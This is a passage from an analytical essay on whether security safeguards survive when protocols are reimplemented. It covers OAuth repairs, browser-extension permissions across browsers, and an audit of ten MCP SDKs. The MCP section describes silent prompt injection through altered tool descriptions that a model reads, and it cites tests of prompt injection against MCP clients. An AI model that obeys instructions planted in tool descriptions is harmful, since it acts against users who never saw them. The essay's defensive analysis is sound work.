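1. The app invents a long random string, the `code_verifier`, and keeps it in her browser session.
2. It computes a hash of that string and sends the result in the authorization request as the `code_challenge`. Anyone can compute the hash from the string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash.
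3. The provider stores the challenge along with the code that it issues.
4. The app sends the original string in its token request. The provider computes the hash again and refuses to issue a token unless the two results match.

PKCE stops the attack on Maya because the attacker's code is tied to the attacker's challenge. When Maya's browser delivers that code, the app either sends the verifier from her session or has none to send, so files.example rejects the request. PKCE also stops a thief who steals Maya's code, since the thief doesn't have her verifier.

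Lodderstedt and colleagues say that providers MUST support PKCE and that "public" apps, those that can't keep a secret, MUST use it. They only recommend it for apps that run on a company's own server and can keep a secret. If a provider accepts requests both with and without a challenge, an attacker can start a connection on their own device, delete the challenge from the request and obtain a code that has no challenge. If Maya's app then sends its verifier with this code, a careless provider has no challenge to compare it with and issues the token.

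The app could prevent this by checking `state`, but Lodderstedt and colleagues had seen developers fail at this for years and conclude that too many apps don't do it. They therefore require the provider to perform a version of the check, by rejecting any verifier that arrives with a code that has no challenge.

### Return addresses and the implicit flow

The 2012 standard allowed an app to register only part of its return address, and some providers accepted patterns. In an example from RFC 9700, a developer registers `https://*.somesite.example/*`, intending to cover every subdomain. A provider that reads the asterisk as "any characters" will also accept `https://attacker.example/.somesite.example` and send the user's code to the attacker.

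Providers MUST now compare the whole return address character by character, except for the port number when a program receives the reply on the user's own computer. They must also refuse unencrypted return addresses, except in the same local case. Hardt had made encryption a SHOULD for these addresses, because "requiring clients to deploy TLS is a significant hurdle for many client developers". That was accurate in 2012, when Sun and Beznosov found that only 21% of the pages that received Facebook logins used encryption.

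The third target of the repairs is the implicit flow, which skips the code and puts the access token straight into the address the browser opens. Hardt included it because it saved a step for apps that run entirely in a browser. But it exposes the token to scripts and browser history, and the provider can't confirm which app is receiving it. RFC 9700 says apps SHOULD NOT use it unless they have dealt with these leaks, and the OAuth 2.1 draft removes it.

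Sun and Beznosov had recommended much of this in 2012. They asked providers to accept only listed return addresses and to let each app register the flow it used so that nobody could obtain its tokens through another flow. Most of their proposals for providers required no new cryptography from the apps.

### What the provider can enforce

| Repair | What the provider can refuse | What still depends on the app's developer |
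|---|---|---|
| `state` | Nothing reliably, because other protections are allowed | Creating a fresh value, tying it to the browser and checking it on return |
| PKCE | Requests without a challenge, if it requires PKCE, and wrong verifiers | Creating a new verifier each time and tying it to the right browser session |
| Exact return addresses | Any address that does not match | Making sure the registered page does not forward visitors to an address of an attacker's choosing |
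| End of the implicit flow | Every request for a token through the browser | Rewriting old apps to use the code flow and keeping the new tokens safe |

Even PKCE relies on the app to create a new verifier for each login. If a developer used the same verifier for every user, the hashes would match and logins would work, but the verifier would no longer tie a code to Maya's browser. Lodderstedt and colleagues encourage providers to look for constant values. A provider can detect these across many logins, but it can't see how the app stores the verifier.

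One of RFC 9700's newer requirements, like `state`, relies on a check by the app that the provider can't verify. It guards against "mix-up" attacks, in which a dishonest provider tricks an app that works with several providers into handing over a code issued by an honest one. The preferred defence is for each provider to include its own identifier in the authorization response. The app MUST compare that identifier with the provider it originally chose, and stop if they differ.

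Providers have also neglected checks that only they could perform. In 2012 Facebook and Microsoft let an app use the same code more than once, which the standard published that October told them to refuse. Lodderstedt and colleagues report that providers "very often ignore" another mandatory check, that the return address in the token request matches the one in the original request. They suspect that the rule did not seem important for security to people reading the specification. Bradner had this failure in mind when he asked authors to explain what goes wrong if someone skips a rule. Honest apps send matching addresses, so their requests never reveal that a provider isn't comparing them.

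This supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. A provider's power to refuse bad requests protects users only if the provider uses it, and ordinary logins work whether or not it does. The app developers' failures fit the hypothesis more directly, but inexperience could also explain many of them, since a secure login is difficult to write and most of these developers were building something else.

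### OAuth 2.1 and the cost of refusing old apps

OAuth 2.1 is meant to combine the standard and its later corrections in one document, so that new developers don't have to find the warnings separately, but it has been delayed. An October 2021 draft by Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt still had a target of July 2021 for submission to the IETF's steering group, which approves standards. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) was still a working document when draft 16 appeared in September 2026 with a target of December.

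Security advice for OAuth keeps growing. By mid-2026 the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page listed a draft update to RFC 9700. Separate guidance for browser-based apps came out as RFC 10017, according to Duende Software's *The Backend for Frontend Pattern Is Now Official IETF Guidance*. RFC 10017 favours having a server component of the app handle the tokens, so that browser scripts never hold them.

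A provider can require PKCE or switch off the implicit flow without waiting for OAuth 2.1. The obstacle is the number of apps already in use, and Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that following their advice may break interoperability. If files.example began to require PKCE, every app that had never sent a challenge would stop connecting, and users would complain to its developer the same day.

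## Browser extensions: Chrome's permission system in other browsers

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as ad blocking or password storage. As with OAuth, a few large companies run the platforms and many outside developers write programs for them. Google launched Chrome's extension system in 2009 with strict limits on what an extension could do. Other browser makers later adopted the same format and kept most of the limits, so this case may be a counterexample to the idea that safeguards are lost when a system is copied.

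### Full access in Firefox, limited access in Chrome

Firefox's extensions, known as add-ons, were already popular by then. About one in three Firefox users ran at least one, according to *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Felt, Saxena and Boodman, 2010). An add-on had all the user's privileges, so it could read or change any of the user's files and start other programs. A malicious website that exploited a bug in an add-on could do the same. Barth and colleagues examined 25 popular add-ons and found that 88% needed less than full privileges. But 76% used more powerful functions than necessary, which made it hard to reduce their privileges.

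Their alternative became Chrome's extension system, which Barth explained in the Chromium Blog post *Security in Depth* (2009). Each extension has a manifest, a file listing the browser functions and websites it needs. An attacker who takes over the extension can use only what is on the list, so a compromised Gmail checker can't access the user's bank account.

Chrome also splits each extension into content scripts, which run inside web pages with few privileges, and a background page, which has most of the privileges but no direct contact with web pages. The two exchange messages. A content script runs in an "isolated world", where it can read and change the page, but the page's own scripts can't reach its variables or functions.

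This design protects users from honest developers' mistakes. It does much less against malicious developers, because spyware and a password manager may both send passwords to a server and need the same permissions. To deal with malicious extensions, Google relied on its extension gallery, where it expected them to get bad reputations and could remove them.

### How well the protections worked

Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, reviewed the 50 most popular Chrome extensions and 50 chosen at random in June 2011. They monitored each extension's network traffic, fed the extension malicious data, read its source code, and built working attacks to confirm their findings. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the 100 extensions. In 27 extensions, an attacker could take over the privileged component.

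Isolation worked best, and only three extensions had vulnerable content scripts. Developers often inserted untrusted data into a page as HTML, which lets any script hidden in the data run. When a content script did this, the hidden script ran with the web page's privileges, so the extension stayed safe. The privileged component had no such protection, and the same mistake caused 20 of its 50 vulnerabilities.

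Since isolation rarely failed, Carlini and colleagues examined what splitting an extension into components would achieve if isolation did fail. In 23 of the 61 extensions they studied with sound content scripts, developers had partly undone the separation Chrome required, so an attacker who controlled the content script could misuse some of the other component's privileges. AdBlock's content script, for example, could send the name of a function for the privileged component to run, so an attacker could send `eval`, which runs any code.

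The manifest limited the damage in about half of the serious cases. Of the 27 extensions with a vulnerable privileged component, 44% would have given an attacker access to every website. The others would have given less access or, in a few cases, none.

Chrome's design had not addressed attackers on the network. Unencrypted scripts and data, which someone on the same public Wi-Fi could alter, accounted for 44 of the 50 vulnerabilities in privileged components. In 31 of the 100 extensions, the developer could have prevented at least one vulnerability by following either of two simple practices, such as using an encrypted connection where one was available. Carlini and colleagues concluded that advising developers was not enough, and calculated that banning unencrypted scripts and scripts embedded in HTML would prevent 47 of the 50 vulnerabilities. The bans would break 80% of the extensions,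 but developers could repair all of them. Partly because of this study, Google adopted slightly stricter bans in Chrome 18, which at first applied only to extensions that used new features.

An earlier study found vulnerabilities in just 0.24% of Firefox add-ons, but it used an automated tool and did not cover network attackers, so the figure doesn't show that Firefox was safer.

### Who copied Chrome

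Some browsers got Chrome's protections without rewriting them. Opera and the current version of Microsoft Edge use Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and inherited its extension system. According to *Academic paper on Chromium extensions* (2010), Chrome's developers also built isolated worlds into WebKit, the browser engine that Chrome then shared with Safari, so that other WebKit programs could use them. In 2012, Carlini and colleagues described Safari's extension platform as identical to Chrome's.

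Firefox is a better test of reimplementation because Mozilla had its own engine and many add-ons. In August 2015, Mozilla's *The Future of Developing Firefox Add-ons* announced WebExtensions, an interface largely compatible with Chrome's. Many developers already maintained separate versions for Firefox and Chrome, and Mozilla wanted the same code to run in both. It also wanted to be able to rebuild Firefox, which was difficult because old add-ons had complete access to the browser's internals. Some edited Firefox's code by searching for patterns in the text, so reformatting a function could break them.

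Security was a further reason. Mozilla expected the permission list to help its reviewers recognise malicious add-ons and finish their reviews sooner.

Mozilla's adoption of Chrome's extension interface hurt developers whose add-ons depended on deep access to the browser. Mozilla admitted that many existing add-ons could not be rebuilt with the new interface as it stood. In *Missing a rationale for WebExtensions* (2015), one developer accepted that the old technology had become a burden but was confused by the choice of Chrome's interface, which he had found restrictive.

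Apple followed in 2020, when Safari began to support web extensions, according to the WebExtensions Community Group's *2025 WECG Berlin F2F, Public Notes, Mar 25* (2025). Browser makers and extension developers meet in this group under the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards.

### One manifest in three browsers

Suppose an extension saves recipes from one website. Its manifest might look like this:

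```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Recipe Saver",
  "version": "1.0",
  "permissions": ["storage", "cookies"],
  "host_permissions": ["https://recipes.example/*"],
  "action": { "default_popup": "save.html" }
}
```

The `storage` permission lets the extension keep its own data. The `cookies` permission lets it read cookies, possibly including those that keep the user logged in, but only for websites listed under `host_permissions`. If the developer added the `scripting` permission, the extension could also have the browser insert scripts into pages on those sites.

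When a user installs an extension, Chrome shows the website it requests in a prompt and grants access immediately. Since Chrome 70, users have been able to limit an extension's access to chosen sites or to when they click on it, according to Google's *User controls for host permissions*. In 2024 Google began testing a menu that makes these controls easier to find. Developers had often worried that Google would change what happens at installation, but Google's *Prepare your extension as we begin testing a new extensions menu* (2024) assured them that extensions would still get access to all the sites they requested. Edge and Opera are built on the same Chromium code.

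Firefox was stricter for a while. *Treat host permissions as optional in MV3 manifest*, by zombie, describes a change in Firefox 100 that made website access optional for extensions with version 3 manifests. The installation prompt no longer listed that access, and users had to grant it separately. Firefox 127 put the websites back in the prompt, according to *host_permissions* in MDN, Mozilla's documentation for web developers, and Firefox now grants access at installation by default. For Recipe Saver, the prompt would show "Access your data for recipes.example". Firefox has no message for the `cookies` or `storage` permissions, according to Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions*.

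Safari does not name the website in its installation prompt. When the user first visits recipes.example, Safari puts a badge on the extension's button. The user can click the button and refuse access or allow it once, for a day or for all websites, as Apple's *Managing Safari web extension permissions* describes.

The browsers also handle updates differently. Suppose version 2.0 of Recipe Saver adds a second website to `host_permissions`:

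| Browser | Shows websites at installation | When access begins | When an update adds a website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes | At installation | Warns the user and may disable the extension |
| Firefox 127 and later | Yes | At installation, by default | Does not show the new website |
| Safari | No | When the user allows it | Asks when the extension next needs the website |

The Chrome entry combines Chromium's *Extension Permissions* with Google's advice that developers can make new permissions optional to keep their extensions from being disabled. The Safari entry comes from a reply to *iOS Safari Web Extension* on Apple's developer forum.

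The same line in the manifest grants access in Chrome but only makes the extension eligible for access in Safari. Apple made the safeguard stricter than Chrome's. Mozilla did too, then moved back towards Chrome's approach, possibly because extensions that install without access can seem broken. A developer who tests only in Chrome may never notice that the extension has to request access in stricter browsers.

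### Whether users understood the warnings

The evidence on this is thin. Someone complained that Firefox's installation prompt left out some permissions, and Mozilla declined to add them. In *Not showing all the permissions of an add-on during installation*, Mozilla replied that its user research had found that people understand a prompt better when it lists fewer permissions, but it gave no figures. Chromium likewise tries to show as few warnings as possible while keeping them accurate. This is sensible if people stop reading long lists, but it means browser makers decide which risks users aren't told about.

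Warnings can also discourage developers from asking for less. In *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions* (2017), a developer describes replacing an extension's access to every website with a list of 193 Google domains. The update made Firefox ask for approval again, and a user complained immediately. The new request was much narrower, but it looked worse because it was longer. Firefox now shows a count and a scrollable list.

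In *Permissions exposure and message changes*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer reported that Safari still warned that his extension might see passwords and credit cards after he had removed every permission except `activeTab`. That permission gives access to the current tab only when the user runs the extension. Firefox shows no message for it at installation, so developers have a reason to choose it.

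A confirmation prompt also has to be protected from the code it guards against. Google's own Voice extension turned phone numbers on web pages into links and asked the user to confirm before it placed a call. But it inserted the prompt into the web page, and Carlini and colleagues found that a malicious site could trigger both the link and the confirmation, placing a call from the user's account without the user's consent.

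### Manifest V3

The current version of the format, Manifest V3, tightened Chrome's rules and caused the biggest disagreement among the browsers.

One new rule bans remotely hosted code, meaning code that an extension downloads and runs after installation. Chrome had already stopped privileged components from loading scripts over unencrypted connections, but a developer could still get a harmless extension through review and later change the script it loaded from a secure server. Under V3, the code must be in the package that the store reviews.

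The ban can also take features away from users. AdGuard, which makes an ad blocker, told the WebExtensions Community Group in March 2025 that Chrome's store had rejected its extension under the remote-code rule. To comply, AdGuard disabled the custom rules and filters that users could add.

The other disputed change affects how extensions block network requests. Under V2, a blocker could make the browser hold each request, such as one for an advertising image, while the blocker's own code decided whether to allow it. In Chrome, V3 reserves this ability for extensions that an organisation's administrator installs. Other blockers use `declarativeNetRequest` to give the browser a list of rules in advance, such as "block everything from ads.example", and the browser applies them.

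The best security argument for Manifest V3's change to ad blocking is that a blocker can work without seeing which pages the user visits. But OSNews' *Mozilla reaffirms it won't remove Manifest v2 support from Firefox* calls V3 an excuse for Google to weaken ad blocking, since advertising is the company's most important source of revenue.

The security case is much stronger for the ban on remote code than for the change to blocking. In Chrome, an extension with permission for a website can still observe the site's requests, so the change stops spyware from altering traffic but not from watching it. Google has addressed some of the complaints by raising the limit on enabled rule lists from 10 to 50 per extension and later letting rules match the headers of a server's reply, according to Google's *What's new*. Neither change lets a blocker run its own code on each request. None of this shows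 which motive Google had, and it could have had both.

Google disabled V2 extensions for all Chrome users in July 2025 and removed the last of them from its store on 31 August 2026, according to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*. That month, Microsoft (2026) announced the next phase of Edge's move to V3 and reported that 95% of the top V2 extensions in its store had switched.

Firefox supports V3 but kept the old form of blocking in it, and it still runs V2 extensions. In August 2026 Mozilla repeated that Firefox would keep supporting uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker that relies on V2. Brave, another Chromium browser, plans to support a few V2 extensions, including uBlock Origin, and Opera says it will continue V2 support too, according to Chipp.in (2026). If the limit on blocking is a safeguard, Mozilla left it out of Firefox deliberately and publicly, unlike a developer who forgets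 to check OAuth's `state` value.

### The W3C group and its tests

W3C had been trying for years to make extensions work the same way across browsers when it began drafting plans for a formal group (Mercier, 2025). The group started work in May 2026. Under W3C's *WebExtensions Working Group Charter* (2026), it will specify a common core of functions, including the permission model and how extensions may ask for consent. It plans to stop at Candidate Recommendation, one stage short of a full W3C standard.

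The charter excludes extension stores, methods for signing extensions and the details of user interfaces. The specification could still require browsers to deny an extension access to websites it hasn't listed, but it is unlikely to settle whether they should prompt users as Chrome does or as Safari does.

The group will add its tests to Web Platform Tests, a suite that the browser makers share. A test could install an extension without the `cookies` permission, try to read a cookie, and check that the browser refuses. This would expose a browser that ignored the manifest, a fault that running ordinary extensions would not reveal.

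The shared tests are too recent to explain why permissions survived when Mozilla and Apple copied them years earlier. In February 2025, *Implement browser.test.addTest to support web platform testing of extensions* (Sawyers, 2025) added a function to WebKit that the tests require. Firefox's list of preparatory tasks was still open that August. The shared program that runs the tests could not run extension tests in Chrome until a 2026 change (Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 60672*).

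Chrome has also begun to copy features from the browsers that copied its extension system. Extensions in Chrome used to call the browser's functions through an object named `chrome`, while other browsers supported the name `browser`. *What's new in web extensions* (Mihajlija, 2026) reports that Chrome 148 added `browser` as well.

### Why the permissions survived

The simplest explanation is that the interface does not work without permissions, which is true for the extension's developer. If Recipe Saver's manifest leaves out `cookies`, the extension can't read cookies, and the developer soon finds out. Every working Chrome extension that Mozilla hoped to attract therefore already listed the permissions it needed.

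The detectability hypothesis is only half true for the browser. Mozilla could have made Firefox read the list of permissions an extension requests and then grant everything anyway, and honest extensions would have run just as well. A simple version of the hypothesis would therefore have predicted weaker enforcement. Mozilla chose to enforce the list because it had had years of trouble with add-ons that could do anything. The permission prompts, which the shared format doesn't specify, did vary between browsers.

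The small number of browser makers probably matters more. Google, Mozilla and Apple control the main browser engines and most extension distribution, employ security specialists, and get the blame when an extension steals passwords. In 2015 Mozilla announced that ordinary versions of Firefox would stop accepting add-ons it had not signed. Its reviewers require readable source code, and Google told the Community Group that Chrome's store completes 90% of its reviews within three days. An agent skill is a folder of instructions that anyone can copy onto a computer without any comparable check.

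Like the app developers who mishandled OAuth, extension developers often skipped protections that Chrome left optional. But Chrome put its main protections in the browser, so a company that wanted to run Chrome's extensions could keep those protections by changing only its own browser. The sample is small, however, because Firefox and Safari are the only major independent copies of Chrome's system, and Mozilla and Apple had their own reasons to want the protections.

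## Model Context Protocol: optional rules and ten official code libraries

Most developers who build an MCP client or server start from an SDK instead of writing the protocol code themselves. By late 2025, the MCP project had official SDKs in ten programming languages, written by different developers from one public specification. If an SDK leaves out a safeguard, the products built on it will probably lack it too.

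In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) checked all ten SDKs against every rule in the specification. They argue that MCP's designers made most rules optional to suit many kinds of agent, and that SDK developers then skipped the optional rules, leaving gaps that attackers can use. They found many gaps, but their figures don't show that optional wording caused them.

### Counting the rules

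Yang and colleagues counted 275 clauses, meaning single requirements marked with a word such as MUST, SHOULD or MAY. Of these, 59 (21.5%) were MUSTs that apply to everyone, 78 (28.4%) were MUSTs that apply under some condition, such as when a server communicates over HTTP, and 138 (50.2%) used weaker words. The paper counts the conditional MUSTs as optional in its headline figure that 78.5% of the rules are optional.

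They include conditional rules because a developer can avoid such a rule by avoiding its condition. That works for a single product, since a server that runs only on the user's own machine can ignore the rules for HTTP, but an SDK that supports HTTP has to follow them. The share of binding rules for SDKs is therefore closer to half (137 of 275).

The paper dates the specification to 8 June 2025 in one place and 18 June in others. The correct date is 18 June, the version date of the rules that Model Context Protocol (2025) published. Revisions followed in November 2025 and July 2026, so some of the 275 clauses no longer exist.

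### The tool-list-change notice

An MCP server can change its tools while a client is connected. Under the June 2025 rules, a server that had declared support for change notices SHOULD send one when its tool list changed. The client could then fetch the new list.

The TypeScript SDK sent this notice automatically when a developer changed a tool. The Python SDK had a function for sending it, but the function that added a tool never called it. A server written with the Python SDK therefore sent no notice when its tools changed, unless its developer knew to send it separately.

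Suppose a user reviews a server's tools and decides that they are harmless, but the server's owner later rewrites one tool's description without notice. The harness shows descriptions to the model, so the model may now read instructions that the user has never seen. Yang and colleagues call this silent prompt injection (prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model reads). A notice would give the application a chance to show the user what changed.

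The example is weaker than it looks, because the server itself sends the notice, and a dishonest server can leave it out whichever SDK it uses. Automatic notices would help mainly with honest servers, or where an attacker can alter a tool's description but not the rest of the server's program. To protect against a dishonest server, a client has to compare the descriptions with the old ones every time it fetches the list.

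The notice signals to clients that a list they have stored is out of date, according to Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, part of the TypeScript manual. It also wasn't designed to warn users. If a client responds by fetching the new list and passing it straight to the model, the altered description will reach the model sooner.

It isn't clear whether the Python SDK broke the rule, because the rule covered only servers that had declared support for the notices, and Yang and colleagues don't establish whether Python servers had. When they reported the omission privately, MCP's security team replied, "We agree that servers should declare this as a best practice," without calling it a vulnerability.

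Some clients have ignored the notice even when a server sent it. *MCP*, a post on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, describes a test server that began with one tool, sent the notice and added another. The new tool stayed unavailable until the session restarted, and the user saw the same behaviour in Claude Code. This inconvenienced the user, who wanted to load tools only when needed, but it also means neither product was using the notice to alert anyone.

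### How the study searched ten SDKs

Checking 275 rules in ten SDKs by hand would take a very long time, and the SDKs' code looks quite different from one language to the next. Yang and colleagues automated the work in three steps:

1. **Put the SDKs into a common form.** Most clauses require a program to do something under some condition, such as sending a notice when a tool changes. The researchers' software listed each SDK's functions, the places where the code calls them and the conditions attached to those calls. The list had the same format for every language.
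2. **Look for each rule.** A language model suggested search terms for a clause, looked them up in the list and read only the matching pieces of source code. It then judged whether the SDK implemented the clause. If its confidence was low, it tried other terms, and as a last resort it searched the whole codebase. For the change notice, it found a sending function in both SDKs, but only the TypeScript code called that function when a tool changed.
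3. **Judge whether an omission matters for security.** A language model considered whether leaving out the clause would let an attacker control what a message contains or when somebody sends it. If it would do neither, the omission counted as an ordinary bug.

The 2,750 checks in the second step cost about $542 in model fees.

Three experts then reviewed 20 flagged and 20 unflagged clauses for each SDK. Of the flagged omissions they reviewed, 86% were real (precision), and the tool had flagged 87% of the real omissions in the sample (recall). Results varied a good deal between SDKs. All 20 flags checked for Swift were right, but 7 of the 20 for Python were wrong.

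If the error rates in each sample hold for the rest of that SDK, about 1,100 of the 1,270 flagged omissions are real, and the tool missed around 180 others. The false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, so the total is probably about right even though many individual entries are wrong. These estimates are rough because each rate is based on only 20 cases.

### Mandatory rules fared no better

The 1,270 flagged omissions amount to 46% of all the checks. Yang and colleagues report that most of them concern optional clauses, and conclude that developers tend to follow the mandatory rules and skip the rest. But most of the clauses are optional by their count, so most omissions would be optional even if developers skipped rules at random. The useful comparison is the share of each kind that went missing:

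| SDK | Flagged as missing | Share of the 59 unconditional MUSTs | Share of the 216 other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 80 | 31% | 29% |
| TypeScript | 82 | 34% | 29% |
| Python | 93 | 29% | 35% |
| C# | 98 | 37% | 35% |
| Java | 106 | 41% | 38% |
| Rust | 116 | 44% | 42% |
| Kotlin | 147 | 61% | 51% |
| Ruby | 167 | 59% | 61% |
| Swift | 170 | 59% | 63% |
| PHP | 211 | 71% | 78% |
| All ten | 1,270 | 47% | 46% |

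The two overall rates are almost the same, and in six of the ten SDKs the mandatory rules were missing slightly more often than the optional ones. The PHP figures contain an error, since the paper also gives that SDK's total as 202, which fits better with the 73 clauses it lists as implemented. Using 202 lowers the overall rate for mandatory rules only slightly, to 45%.

This comparison calls for caution. The experts' review doesn't show whether the tool was equally accurate for both kinds of rule. The 275 clauses come from the whole specification, so they presumably include some that only an application can carry out, such as asking a person to approve a sensitive call, and an SDK can hardly be faulted for omitting those. The paper also combines conditional MUSTs with SHOULDs and MAYs in its results, which could hide a higher omission rate for SHOULDs alone.

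Yang and colleagues recommend changing the most important SHOULDs to MUSTs, but their results give little reason to expect that this would be enough. They didn't record whether the program at the other end would notice each omission, so the study isn't a direct test of the detectability hypothesis. It does count against the rival explanation that safeguards survive when the specification uses strong wording.

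### 1,265 risks and 26 reports

In the third step, the model classed 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable and five as ordinary bugs. The 1,265 is best read as a count of missing rules. Nearly every rule in a protocol governs what a message contains or when a program sends it, so nearly every omission passes the test. The experts who checked the second step didn't check the third, and Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that many omissions may have no effect on security.

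One of the three cases that the paper describes in detail shows that an "exploitable" omission can matter very little. A ping is a short message that checks whether the other program is still responding. Under the June 2025 rules, the frequency of pings SHOULD be configurable, but the Python SDK had no such setting. Yang and colleagues classed this as a risk because someone could send enough pings to exhaust the other side's resources. But a setting for how often a program sends its own pings would not limit how many an attacker sends. The Python maintainers gave the report priority P3, which Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* defines as "nice to haves, rare edge cases". The July 2026 revision removed pings from the protocol, according to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026).

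A much more serious case involves the Python client. A client MUST NOT send a server any access token except one issued by that server's own authorization server, the service that handles its logins. The Python client checked only that it had a token and that the token hadn't expired. It could therefore send a token meant for one service to another, whose operator might then be able to act as the user. The maintainers gave the bug report P0, their highest priority.

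Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports. They call these a random sample in the abstract, but 20 concerned the Python SDK, which accounts for only 7% of the omissions. MCP's security team confirmed three private reports about change notices. The Python maintainers marked 15 of the 20 Python reports as "ready for work" and set aside the other five as duplicates of planned conformance tests. The Go maintainers confirmed one of two reports, and the TypeScript maintainers confirmed the only one they received. That makes 20 acknowledged reports, or under 2% of the claimed risks.

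The acknowledgements also confirm less than the paper implies. The maintainers agreed that something was missing, which doesn't establish that an attacker could exploit it. The 23 reports to the SDK teams were public, so the researchers responsibly described the omissions as missing features and left out how anyone might exploit them. In MCP's labelling system, "ready for work" means a report has enough information for someone to start on it.

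The priority labels are more informative. Five of the Python reports received one of the two highest priorities. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / modelcontextprotocol/python-sdk issues and pull requests* lists three high-priority reports that appear to be among them, and all three concern access tokens or login. The maintainers seem to have considered omissions dangerous mainly when they affected credentials.

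The researchers filed so few reports because each took about half an hour to prepare, and reporting everything would have taken more than 500 hours. Maintainers also typically needed about two days to respond to each report. They invited the researchers to turn their findings into tests instead.

### Whether the variety of agents explains the gaps

Yang and colleagues give a reasonable account of why MCP has so many optional rules. One server may add tools as it runs, while another has a fixed set. If the specification required every server to implement change notices, the fixed server's developer would have to write code that never runs. Yang and colleagues present this as the designers' deliberate choice, but it is their own inference. The statement of MCP's purpose they quote lists code editors, chat interfaces and custom workflows as possible uses, but doesn't explain why any rule is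 a SHOULD.

The variety of agents is a good reason to attach conditions to rules, but a weaker reason to make them recommendations. A rule that a server MUST notify clients if its tools change would require nothing of a server whose tools never change. The rule might be too strict for a busy server that can't keep a connection open to every client, so there could still be a case for SHOULD, but that case rests on the cost of running servers and has little to do with what different agents need.

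The argument also suits individual products better than SDKs. A developer with a fixed set of tools can do without notices, but an SDK must also serve developers whose tools change every hour. MCP's maintainers seem to agree, since they now sort the official SDKs into three tiers and require Tier 1 SDKs to implement every non-experimental feature, including the optional ones.

Variety among agents also can't explain the missing token check, because no kind of agent benefits from sending a user's token to the wrong server. Nor does it explain the 275 flagged omissions of unconditional MUSTs, since those rules apply to every agent.

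Lack of time is a simpler explanation. By the paper's count, the specification went through five versions in roughly a year. The Ruby SDK was first released in May 2025, a month before the version of the specification that the researchers checked it against, and was missing about 60% of the clauses. Python, TypeScript and Go had the fewest omissions, and all three were among the four SDKs in Model Context Protocol's Tier 1 by mid-2026. This is only a correlation, and popular SDKs also have more users to report bugs. But lack of time would explain gaps in both mandatory and optional rules.

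### What the SDKs do now

By April 2026, differences between SDKs had become an open concern within the project. Carleton (2026) warned in the announcement of a conference talk, *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, that subtle differences "undermine the protocol's core promise". Nobody has published a repeat of the ten-SDK study, so the current state of the SDKs must be pieced together from manuals and test results.

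The Python SDK still doesn't send the tool-list-change notice by itself. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, a developer who adds a tool announces it on a separate line:

```python
mcp.add_tool(export_records)
await ctx.notify_tools_changed()
```

If the developer forgets the second line, the tool still works but the client receives no notice. Clients can also miss the notice when several copies of a server share the traffic, because by default each copy notifies only the clients connected to it. The manual includes a warning that "nothing fails" in this case, so developers might never detect the problem. The Ruby SDK likewise provides a method that the developer has to call.

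TypeScript servers still send the notice automatically in many cases. But for remote servers on the July 2026 protocol, the SDK now creates a new server object for each request, and the developer has to announce changes through a separate object. The TypeScript SDK is now more like the Python one in this respect.

The protocol has changed more than the SDKs' handling of the notice. Clients now have to ask for change notices, and a server MUST NOT send a type that the client hasn't requested. Every tool list must also include how long, in milliseconds, the client may treat it as fresh, so a client can fetch the list again when that time runs out, even if no notice arrives. This design is sturdier because a client can detect a missing field but not a missing notice. But the server still chooses the time, and fetching a new list doesn't require the application to compare it with the old one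 or show the user any differences.

The token problem has had more attention. Under the July 2026 rules, clients MUST key stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them and MUST NOT reuse them with a different one. *Python SDK*, a comparison by the software vendor Zuplo, reports that version 2.0.0 checks the issuer's identity during login and that version 1.29.0 does not. This check is related to the one that Yang and colleagues found missing, but it happens at a different point. According to Model Context Protocol, developers now get version 2 by default, though projects can stay on version 1 and still receive security patches. The high-priority token reports are all closed, but Ecosyste.ms doesn't record whether they were closed because of a fix.

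The PHP library, which had the most omissions, has improved unevenly. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that in an official audit in August 2026, it passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Of the 40 failures, 38 concerned login, and the developers had listed all 38 in advance as known missing work. Some of that work, such as registering a client, affects whether a user can connect at all, but a client that never checks who issued a token may still connect normally. The library's server side may still have some of its earlier gaps despite passing every test, because Model Context Protocol's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs* doesn't require tests for security advice on hardening an implementation.

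Version 2 of the Python SDK is stricter than version 1 about servers' answers, but its low-level server interface is less strict about tool inputs. The client now checks that a server's answers follow the protocol, and it raises an error for some faulty answers that version 1 accepted. In version 1, the low-level server interface compared a tool's inputs with the declared format before running the tool. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Python SDK*, version 2 still sends clients that format but no longer enforces it at this level, so developers who use the interface have to write the mandatory input checks themselves.

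## Tool approval in applications that use the Model Context Protocol

An SDK has no user interface for asking permission, so the applications built on it have to supply the prompts. The rule that a human SHOULD be able to deny tool calls, through any user interface the developer chooses, dates from the first version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The July 2026 version is still the newest, since the maintainers have scheduled the next release for 30 March 2027, according to a November post by Model Context Protocol.

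The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification is stricter, at least in tone. It states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", though again with the ambiguous lower-case "must". Neither text specifies what counts as consent, so a user who clicks "always allow" has arguably consented to later calls as well.

Neither text covers an agent that works while its user is asleep. The maintainers presented a draft extension for file transfers in November 2026 that does cover this case. Under the draft, the host gets the user's approval before it sends a file. If no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the file is sent.

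### Seven clients, four attacks

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports November 2025 tests of how seven applications used this freedom. A companion paper, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026), has the same versions, attacks and results, so the two almost certainly describe one experiment.

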